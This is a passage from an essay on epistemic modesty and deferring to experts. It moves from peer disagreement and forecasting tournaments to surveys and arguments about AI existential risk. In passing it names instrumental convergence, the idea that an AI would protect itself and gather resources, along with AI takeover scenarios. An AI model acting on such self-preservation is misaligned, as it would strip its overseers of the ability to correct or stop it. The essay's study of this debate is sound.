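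| 1,000 | 0.03*s* | 0.55*s* |

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts are only about as informative as three independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. That is a reason to be less sure of the consensus, but it doesn't by itself justify siding with a dissenter, whose error is still *s* or more.

The experts' shared mistakes affect how much weight a dissenter deserves. Suppose an outsider is as accurate as any one of the hundred experts but shares none of their common mistakes. The combination with the smallest expected error gives her about 23 percent of the weight, rather than the 1 percent she would get as one peer among 101. If her typical error is twice theirs, she gets about 7 percent. So the rule that nobody counts for more than one peer is wrong when some people's errors are more independent than others'. Lewis could probably accept this, since he discounts the world's many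 believers in God partly because they didn't form their belief independently. But outsiders can rarely show that they are independent. For example, someone who learned economics from a popular blog shares his mistakes with its other readers.

### Where plain averaging fails

Lewis admits that averaging isn't exactly the right rule, and gives an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Someone flips two coins out of sight, then tells you how the first landed and tells a friend how the second landed. You each state the probability that both are heads. You heard "heads", so you say 1/2, and your friend also says 1/2. The average is 1/2, but each of you can now be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had heard "tails" would have said 0.

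Lewis expects a more precise rule to give much the same results as averaging. That is plausible for Adam and Beatrice, who have shared all their evidence, but less so for people with different evidence, as the drug example showed.

Deference also causes trouble when people defer to others who have already deferred. Suppose Beatrice takes Lewis's advice and announces 0.6 instead of 0.4. Charlie, another peer, has looked at the tree and thinks 0.4. He averages the three numbers and gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. The right answer was (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.53. Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times, because half of Adam's opinion was already included in Beatrice's announcement. In a large community, people can end up deferring to a consensus that few of them would have reached on their own.

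Lewis therefore proposes that people keep two credences. Beatrice should usually tell others her credence by her own lights, 0.4, because that is the one they can combine with theirs. She should bet according to her all-things-considered credence. A commenter worried that anyone who announces one number and acts on another will look dishonest, so it is probably best to give both and label them.

### What philosophers think

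Philosophers call a view *conciliatory* if it requires people to move their opinions substantially toward those of a peer who disagrees, and *steadfast* if it sometimes lets them keep roughly the opinions they had. Lewis and Elga hold conciliatory views. Thomas Kelly is the best-known critic of the equal weight view. Kelly (2006) traced the intuition that disagreement should shake one's confidence to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, but argued that someone who has judged the shared evidence correctly may stand by that judgment.

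Kelly later took a more moderate position. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) describes two people whose shared evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some claim. Both misread it, and one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they split the difference, they agree on 0.8, and the equal weight view says this is now reasonable. Kelly finds that absurd, since the evidence still makes the claim more likely false than true. He thinks the reasonable credence depends both on the original evidence and on what one's peers make of it. A mathematician with a correct proof should become less confident if her colleagues reject it, but the proof still gives her some reason to believe the result.

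Kelly seems right about what the evidence supports, but the two people can't use his view to decide whether to change their minds, because neither can tell from his own perspective that he has misread the evidence. A mathematician whose proof contains a subtle error would feel just as entitled to stand by it as one whose proof is correct.

Kelly comes much closer to Lewis when the crowd is large. He accepts that as more peers reach their views independently, their opinions eventually swamp the original evidence. Elga likewise thinks that someone with 99 independent peers should give her own assessment about a hundredth of the weight. But he also thinks that people have far fewer peers on controversial subjects than they suppose. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about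 most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is about abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's position.

Lewis can't generally let people discount someone's judgment because of what he says about the disputed question, since anyone could then dismiss the experts. As he told a commenter, a crank who thinks there are only as many real numbers as whole numbers could conclude from their disagreement that mathematicians are fools. A critic answered with a case in which two people seem equally good judges of whether a sleeping pill works, until one of them, Geoff, starts arguing from homeopathy. The critic is right that Geoff should now get less weight, because what someone says about the disputed question can be evidence of how well he reasons. But Lewis can accommodate this case, since medical experts overwhelmingly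 reject homeopathy too. The hard cases are those in which only the person discounting the other's judgment can see anything wrong with the argument.

### Does modesty refute itself?

Few epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) accept a view as strong as Lewis's, so if he defers to them on this question too, he should apparently give it up. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, makes this objection to the equal weight view, which says to give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Someone who is 90 percent confident in that view and meets a peer who is 10 percent confident in it has to drop to 50 percent, and then has little reason to keep following it.

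Lewis replies that some opponents may only mean that people are *entitled* to hold their ground, not that they will be more accurate if they do. He adds that many theories, including milder forms of modesty, run into trouble when applied to themselves. In the end he asks people to be modest about everything except the norms of modesty, an exception he admits is inelegant.

Bogardus (2009) defends the equal weight view by distinguishing between what people know from reports and what they know by direct acquaintance, and uses the same distinction to answer the charge that the view defeats itself. His idea is presumably that someone who sees directly why equal weight is right doesn't need to consider how many people agree. But people who are wrong also think they see things directly.

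The objection doesn't show that equal weight is false, since philosophers' dislike of it doesn't change the arithmetic of averaging. But by making an exception, Lewis concedes that a person may follow an argument against the majority of experts on at least one question, and he needs to explain why there is only one. The experts don't seem to be moving toward his view either. *More Hope for Conciliationism*, one of the more recent papers in the debate, says that conciliatory views have received largely negative attention. However, *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* answers Kelly by arguing that equal weight, or something close to it, must be correct.

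A related problem appears in *Epistemic modesty*. Any method of reasoning might be flawed, so a modest person should be slightly less confident than the method recommends. But that adjustment is also a method that might be flawed, so he should adjust again, and so on. If each round removes a tenth of the distance from 50 percent, a credence of 90 percent falls to 86, then to about 82, and eventually to almost 50. A modest person has to use his own judgment to decide where to stop.

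### Which experts?

As Yudkowsky pointed out, a modest person also needs his own judgment to decide whom to defer to. If someone in the early 1940s had asked whether anyone would soon build a bomb vastly more powerful than existing ones, most explosives specialists would have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, he would have had to know that the question was really about atomic nuclei, and by then he would have done a good part of the work of answering it himself.

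Lewis suggests checking whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or whether a third party with access to both had picked a side. The American and German governments had both taken the physicists seriously. But as a commenter noted, an ordinary person at the time could hardly have found this out without risking being shot. The test works better for public disputes than for secret weapons programs.

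He also suggests using your own judgment to break the question into parts, and then deferring on each part. For example, astronomers once dismissed space travel as infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but they weren't experts on whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it. This seems like good advice, but it is much less modest than the original thesis, because the answer to a question often depends on how you divide it up.

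Lewis's own credences show how much discretion remains when one defers to experts. When Carl Shulman, a researcher who had challenged him on hard cases, asked for numbers, Lewis put the probability that God exists at about 0.1. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists. Lewis mostly discounts the philosophers of religion because people who already believe in God are more likely to take up the subject. That is reasonable, but a theist could discount the atheists with a similar story about who goes into academic philosophy. Lewis acknowledges that such adjustments leave room to fudge the result.

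### Experts who are wrong together

The first half of Yudkowsky's book is largely about experts whose incentives lead them astray. Lewis replies by asking, "How are you better?" Showing that economists forecast poorly or are ideologically biased isn't enough, because amateurs may have the same faults and know less economics. Even a badly distorted system can favor true conclusions. A drug company wants favorable trial results whether or not its drug works, but it gets them more easily if the drug does work.

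This is a good answer to someone who wants to replace the experts' view with his own, but a weaker one to someone who only wants to be less confident that the experts are right, because the second person can discount the central bankers' agreement on tight money without being any good at monetary policy.

Lewis also doubts that anyone can reliably tell when the experts are wrong. He thinks the best contrarians resemble venture capitalists, who succeed more often than chance but still fail most of the time. Suppose the experts are right 90 percent of the time, but only 80 percent when a certain contrarian attacks them. The attack doubles the chance that they are wrong, so it is worth noticing, but the experts are still the better bet. Lewis's picture of contrarians is only an impression, though, since he names none and doesn't count how often they are right or wrong.

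If you have evidence that the experts haven't seen, Lewis recommends predicting what they would think after seeing it, and then showing it to them. A contrarian and a skeptic could bet on the result by hiring an expert to read the argument. The skeptic pays the fee if the expert changes his mind, and otherwise the contrarian does. This won't work where experts have strong reasons not to change their minds, but it would expose many bad arguments cheaply.

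### Would everyone stop thinking?

If everybody deferred, nobody would discover anything. Lewis accepts this and again answers by distinguishing two credences. A researcher can believe by her own lights that the experts are wrong, spend years trying to prove it, and still think, all things considered, that she probably won't succeed. He quotes Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theory of money but sees "no objective reason to favor my view over Krugman's". Sumner says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own.

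Juries show why this division of labor can work. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust considers 99 jurors who hear the same evidence and vote without talking to each other. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the rest, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. Each juror should therefore trust the majority over himself, but the majority is that reliable only because each one votes by his own standards. If the other 98 copied the first juror, the verdict would be right 60 percent of the time.

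The practical difficulty with deferring to experts is that it may weaken the motivation to do original work. Lewis allows that people who do groundbreaking work may have to be overconfident, and that few could devote their lives to a theory they expect to be wrong. He regards this as a drawback to reduce rather than celebrate. But if he is right about the psychology, a community that followed his advice might make fewer discoveries, and he doesn't estimate how many fewer.

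### What forecasting tournaments show

A commenter on Yudkowsky's chapter about modesty suggested a direct test. Yudkowsky could enter one of the world-event forecasting tournaments funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and try to qualify as a "superforecaster". The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave that name to the best performers in their Good Judgment Project, which competed in an earlier IARPA tournament. The commenter thought the results favored modesty, because careful averages of many people's forecasts beat almost every individual. Another commenter replied that they favored Yudkowsky, because some people are much better than others and can find out that they are.

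AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that teams were 23 percent more accurate than individuals on average. It also reports that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10 percent, prediction markets (where people bet on the outcomes) beat those teams by about 20 percent, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30 percent. These percentages appear to be reductions in the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. If they compound, the superforecasters' error was roughly 40 to 50 percent below the crowd's.

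Teams and markets forecast better than individuals, and combining superforecasters' forecasts beats almost all of them individually. Both findings support Lewis. Superforecasters also beat the markets, which helps Yudkowsky against anyone who thinks that nobody can know he is better than average. This doesn't contradict Lewis, who lists superforecasters among the people one should defer to, but it does show that a plain average of everyone's forecasts wastes information. One commenter said Tetlock had told him that a superforecaster's predictions were about 10 to 30 times as useful as other people's.

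The project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by 25 or 30 percent. This result is more awkward for Lewis, because someone following his advice before the tournament would surely have deferred to the analysts. But the winning forecasts came from volunteers whose predictions the project scored and combined, not from lone dissenters trusting their own reasoning. The project also beat the official control group by 60 percent in its first year and 78 percent in its second, according to a passage that Alexander copied in *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*. He wondered what the rival university teams had been doing, since asking people to predict things and seeing who was right seemed the most obvious approach.

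The commenters also argued about "extremizing", which means pushing an average forecast further from 50 percent, for example from 70 to 80 percent. It can help because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so hedges. Extremizing improved the average forecasts of ordinary forecasters but made those of superforecasters worse. One commenter took this as a sign of modesty, since superforecasters had presumably already learned from each other and adjusted. Another thought they might have ignored weaker forecasters. Both explanations fit the result, so it doesn't favor Lewis or Yudkowsky.

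All of this evidence comes from questions that events settled fairly quickly. Most of the disputes that Lewis and Yudkowsky care about have no scores. One commenter thought these were the cases where they really disagreed. Yudkowsky would give more weight to people who reason well, for instance by using Bayes's rule or revising their estimates often, while a modest person doubts that such weights would be more accurate than a plain average. A tournament could test this by fixing the weights in advance, based only on how people reason, and checking whether the weighted average is more accurate than the plain one.

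## When may someone disagree with the experts about AI risk?

Yudkowsky cares most about the disagreement over whether AI will wipe out humanity, which no tournament can settle in time to be useful. The worry is that nobody can be sure what an AI system will aim for, because companies train these systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line. If a system became far more capable than people and its aims conflicted with their survival, they might not be able to stop it. Research on preventing this is called AI alignment. In the first chapter of his book, Yudkowsky recalls that almost nobody worked on alignment before 2015, and asks whether he should have concluded that there was nothing useful to do.

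In the supplement *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) connects the book's ideas to his AI work and his fiction. The piece is an imaginary conversation, set in 2010, about the Harry Potter novel he was then writing for a fan site. A visitor from 2014 reveals that the novel will become the most reviewed of the site's more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories, and that it will bring a gold medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad to his institute's workshops. Yudkowsky's character says he would have given a success of that size about a 10 percent chance. A critic, Pat Modesto, says 0.1 percent and asks how the average story of this kind does. Yudkowsky complains that critics like Pat can always find a reference class that predicts failure.

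The success was real, but Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew about it. A fair test would also count his long shots that failed. A novelist also finds out fairly quickly whether people like the book, whereas an alignment researcher may not find out whether a method works until it is too late.

In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson raises a related problem. Broken institutions explain how someone can beat official advice at home, but Yudkowsky also claims that his institute "can do better than academia", even though it has to work through an institution too. He argues that the institute can avoid academia's bad incentives because individual donors support it. Transformer, a publication about AI, makes a similar point about the wider field, whose researchers escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions but may also have lost some of its strengths.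 One of those strengths is criticism from colleagues who don't share the worry about AI risk.

### What the surveys found

Someone who wants to defer on AI risk could follow the researchers who build AI, those who work on its safety, forecasters with good records, or staff at the leading companies. These groups overlap, but their estimates of the risk can differ by more than a factor of ten.

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, some respondents were asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 percent. Others, chosen at random, were asked only about cases where people fail to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. These answers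 are inconsistent for the group as a whole, because failing to control AI is just one of the ways it could cause such an outcome. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the survey that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the *FAQ*.

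In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve forecasts, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They made predictions about various threats, argued with each other, and could earn money by being persuasive. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, according to Hadshar, writing with the institute.

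The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. The most recent figures on catastrophe, from May and June 2026, are in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They concern an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a much lower threshold than extinction. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

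| Group | Year | Sample | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 29 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 88 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, slow AI progress | 2026 | Panel of 339 at launch | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
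| Panel experts, rapid AI progress | 2026 | Panel of 339 at launch | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |

These numbers are uncertain because answers can depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 the institute reported that members of the public gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. Others, who answered in odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, gave about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts doubts that anything similar explains the researchers' 5 percent, since someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. That seems right, but repeating the experiment on AI researchers would be a better test.

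*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 question and got a median of 10 percent, with most answers close together. This new kind of consensus means very little, because the models learned from much of the same text. A modest person shouldn't count them as 241 independent opinions.

### Who was right about the speed of AI progress?

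Some of the tournament's short-term questions have now resolved, and both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers AI models' results on three written tests and gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts gave these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent. For the Olympiad result alone, experts gave 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

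The four outcomes favor the experts by perhaps 2.5 to 1. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four outcomes and comparing the products gives about 65 to 1, but that calculation treats the outcomes as independent. They all depended on how fast AI improved, so they are closer to a single surprise. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction.

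The superforecasters' mistake about speed gives them some reason to worry more, but it doesn't show that the worried experts are right about extinction. The 2026 panel's medians, 10 percent for rapid progress and 2 percent for slow, give a rough idea of how much the mistake should matter. Suppose someone raises their probability of rapid progress from 20 to 60 percent and treats every other case as slow. Their estimate of the risk by 2100 rises from 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 percent. That is nearly double, but still far below Yudkowsky's level of alarm.

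People who worry about AI can also forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, three quarters of whom thought human-level AI had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to "extremely bad" outcomes. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. That counts against the idea that people worry about AI only because they believe the hype.

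### Have the skeptics engaged with the arguments?

People worried about AI risk often say that the unworried experts haven't studied the case for it, and there is some evidence for this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. An expert's disagreement seems to be weak evidence against an argument the expert has never heard.

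But the economist Philip Trammell has pointed out a problem with discounting such experts. Noosphere89 (2025) reposted his explanation in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. People who find the opening arguments for an unusual claim weak lose interest, so only those who find the claim plausible go on to hear the rest. After a few rounds of this, most of those who know the arguments well believe the claim, even if a random person made to hear them all would not.

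For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers are already worried about AI risk. Fifty of them go on to study it, and so do 50 of the 900 who aren't worried. Half of the people studying AI risk are then worried, before any argument has persuaded anyone. Among the 900 who don't study it, 50 are worried, or about 6 percent. A survey would find that the researchers who know most about AI risk are about nine times as likely to be worried as the others, which would look like evidence that the arguments are persuasive.

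Lewis discounts philosophers of religion for this kind of reason, so he should probably discount safety researchers somewhat too. But selection can also work in the other direction, since people who think AI might kill everyone may prefer not to build it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

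Trammell adds that long arguments make believers feel especially secure. Say an argument has five steps, and 80 percent of the people who reach each step accept it. Only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, accept the whole argument. Yet each skeptic rejects a step that 80 percent of the people who reached it accept. Believers can therefore conclude that each skeptic is making an unpopular mistake, even though two thirds of the people who started are skeptics.

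The commenter Raemon objected that this only considers whom to defer to. He had spent about four years reading critics of AI risk, including Hanson, and became more worried because they didn't seem to understand the main points. He may well have been right about them, but in Trammell's model, a believer would have the same impression of the critics even if the argument for AI risk were bad. A more useful check would be to have people with no settled view read both sides and say which had missed the point.

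### Separating persuasion from selection

The clean way to test whether the arguments persuade researchers is to choose at random who studies them. A random 100 of the 1,000 researchers would include about 10 who were already worried. If 30 were worried after studying the best case on both sides, and a comparison group stayed at 10, the arguments would have persuaded about 20 people. Whoever ran the study would need to follow up with anyone who quit, and ask again some months later, when the effect of a good speaker had worn off.

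The studies so far don't quite address this question. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a talk Soares gave at Harvard. Soares is president of Yudkowsky's institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The mean rose by less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

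The mean estimate among AI researchers in 2023 was 16.2 percent. The audience's mean was already 34 points higher before Soares spoke, and his talk added about 6 more. Part of the gap is due to wording, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume AI development would go largely unimpeded, but most of it probably reflects who came. The talk did persuade some newcomers, since 9 of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the 10 self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. There was no comparison group, and everyone answered the second survey right after hearing the case for worry.

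In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else. So the headline figure doesn't depend on people who came to the survey already worried about AI. People who had thought about it a lot gave somewhat higher figures, but that could be because thinking about it persuaded them or because people who were already worried were more likely to think about it.

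The disagreement also persists when both sides do engage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, despite the prize money. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9 percent of its superforecasters, so the two groups may have started with quite different assumptions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's second attempt, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much toward the other, though the skeptics had certainly engaged with the arguments and the worried participants had heard the replies.

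### Yudkowsky's record on AI

If the arguments are hard to judge, another option is to look at how often the person making them has been right. Yudkowsky's own book mentions a bet he lost to the friend who had questioned him about Japan. The friend bet that AI performance on certain measures would improve faster than Yudkowsky expected, and it did. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, pointed out in 2022 that the young Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. (Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time, so this shouldn't count for much now.)

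Yudkowsky also has a notable forecasting success. In early 2022, he gave AI at least a 16 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, which it did. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects smoother progress, gave it 8 percent, and the superforecasters' figure was about a seventh of Yudkowsky's. But this is only one event, and even Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was unlikely.

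His record is a reason not to defer to him heavily, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Some of his defenders reply that people should judge his arguments directly. That's fair for the steps a reader can check, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's record. But some steps in the case for AI risk are guesses about machines that don't exist yet, and the guesser's record is relevant to those.

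Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, pressed Yudkowsky on this in a series of conversations published in 2021. Yudkowsky relied heavily on the idea that very capable minds will tend to pursue goals consistently, as described by expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. Ngo asked what the idea had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard. He argued that Newton's theory of gravity can predict a new planet because it is about things like planets, while probability theory is more like arithmetic. He thought the sensible question was whether real minds resemble the abstraction.

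Yudkowsky also suspected that Ngo was applying modest epistemology. Ngo answered that he was defending rigor "of the sort that's valuable even if you're the only person in the world". He said he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had a precise idea or just an evocative metaphor, and that predictions would help him find out.

Ngo seems right that he wasn't appealing to modesty. He was asking what the theory rules out, whereas a modest person would ask who believes it. Yudkowsky is right that an abstraction can be useful without having led to a discovery like that of Neptune. But without predictions, an outsider has little to judge the idea by except his own sense that it fits, and believers in bad theories have that sense too.

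Alexander's position is between the two camps. In his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described most people in AI safety, himself included, as confused and uncertain, with estimates of catastrophe such as 5, 15 or 30 percent. He guessed that Yudkowsky's institute would say 95 to 99 percent. He took the book's main argument seriously but thought its story of an AI takeover read like overly dramatic science fiction. His view is therefore fairly close to that of many AI researchers, and someone who accepts epistemic modesty could hold it with little inconsistency.

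### Worry inside the companies

By late 2026, the worry has spread to people who build the most advanced systems. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25 percent for an existential catastrophe in interviews, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes, though their companies keep developing AI at full speed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

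People at the AI companies have seen models that outsiders haven't, so they are epistemic superiors on how those models behave. Many of them also own shares that could lose value if governments slowed AI development, so their concern isn't obviously self-serving. But worried people may be more likely to join a company known for safety research, and colleagues influence each other.

The skeptics can accept that these insiders know their own models best. Klainerman, a mathematician, grants that some AI systems can now modify themselves in ways that make them better at further modifications, but he doesn't think this shows that general intelligence will keep accelerating on its own. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on that question. Other skeptics, among the forecasters on the 2026 panel, thought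 smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Killing everyone is also very hard, and a forecaster who starts from how rarely anything comes close will need strong evidence to put the chance at 10 percent.

The expert view that a modest person would defer to has changed less than one might think. In 2016, the year before Yudkowsky's book came out, AI researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5 percent. A modest person who dismissed AI risk in 2017 was therefore following an impression of what the experts thought rather than their actual views. Today, a reasonable average of the main groups' estimates gives perhaps a 1 to 10 percent chance of extinction or something similar, depending mostly on how much weight the superforecasters get. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of AI-caused extinction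 or near-extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*.

That is far below Yudkowsky's estimate but far above the figure of less than 0.01 percent that *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. Both men may have good reasons by their own lights, but by Lewis's standards neither should hold such an extreme credence all things considered.

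The two camps also disagree less about precautions than about how likely extinction is. With about 8 billion people alive, a 3 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 240 million lives, which would justify a great deal of safety research. It is much less clear that it would justify stopping AI development altogether, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, because stopping would also give up or delay whatever good the technology would do in the other 97 percent of cases.

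The companies could help outsiders decide how far to trust their employees by letting a group of skeptical superforecasters and academics work with the unreleased models under a confidentiality agreement, and publishing the group's risk estimates from before and after. If the estimates rose sharply, the employees' worry would probably be due to what they have seen, but if the estimates barely changed, selection and workplace culture would look like better explanations.
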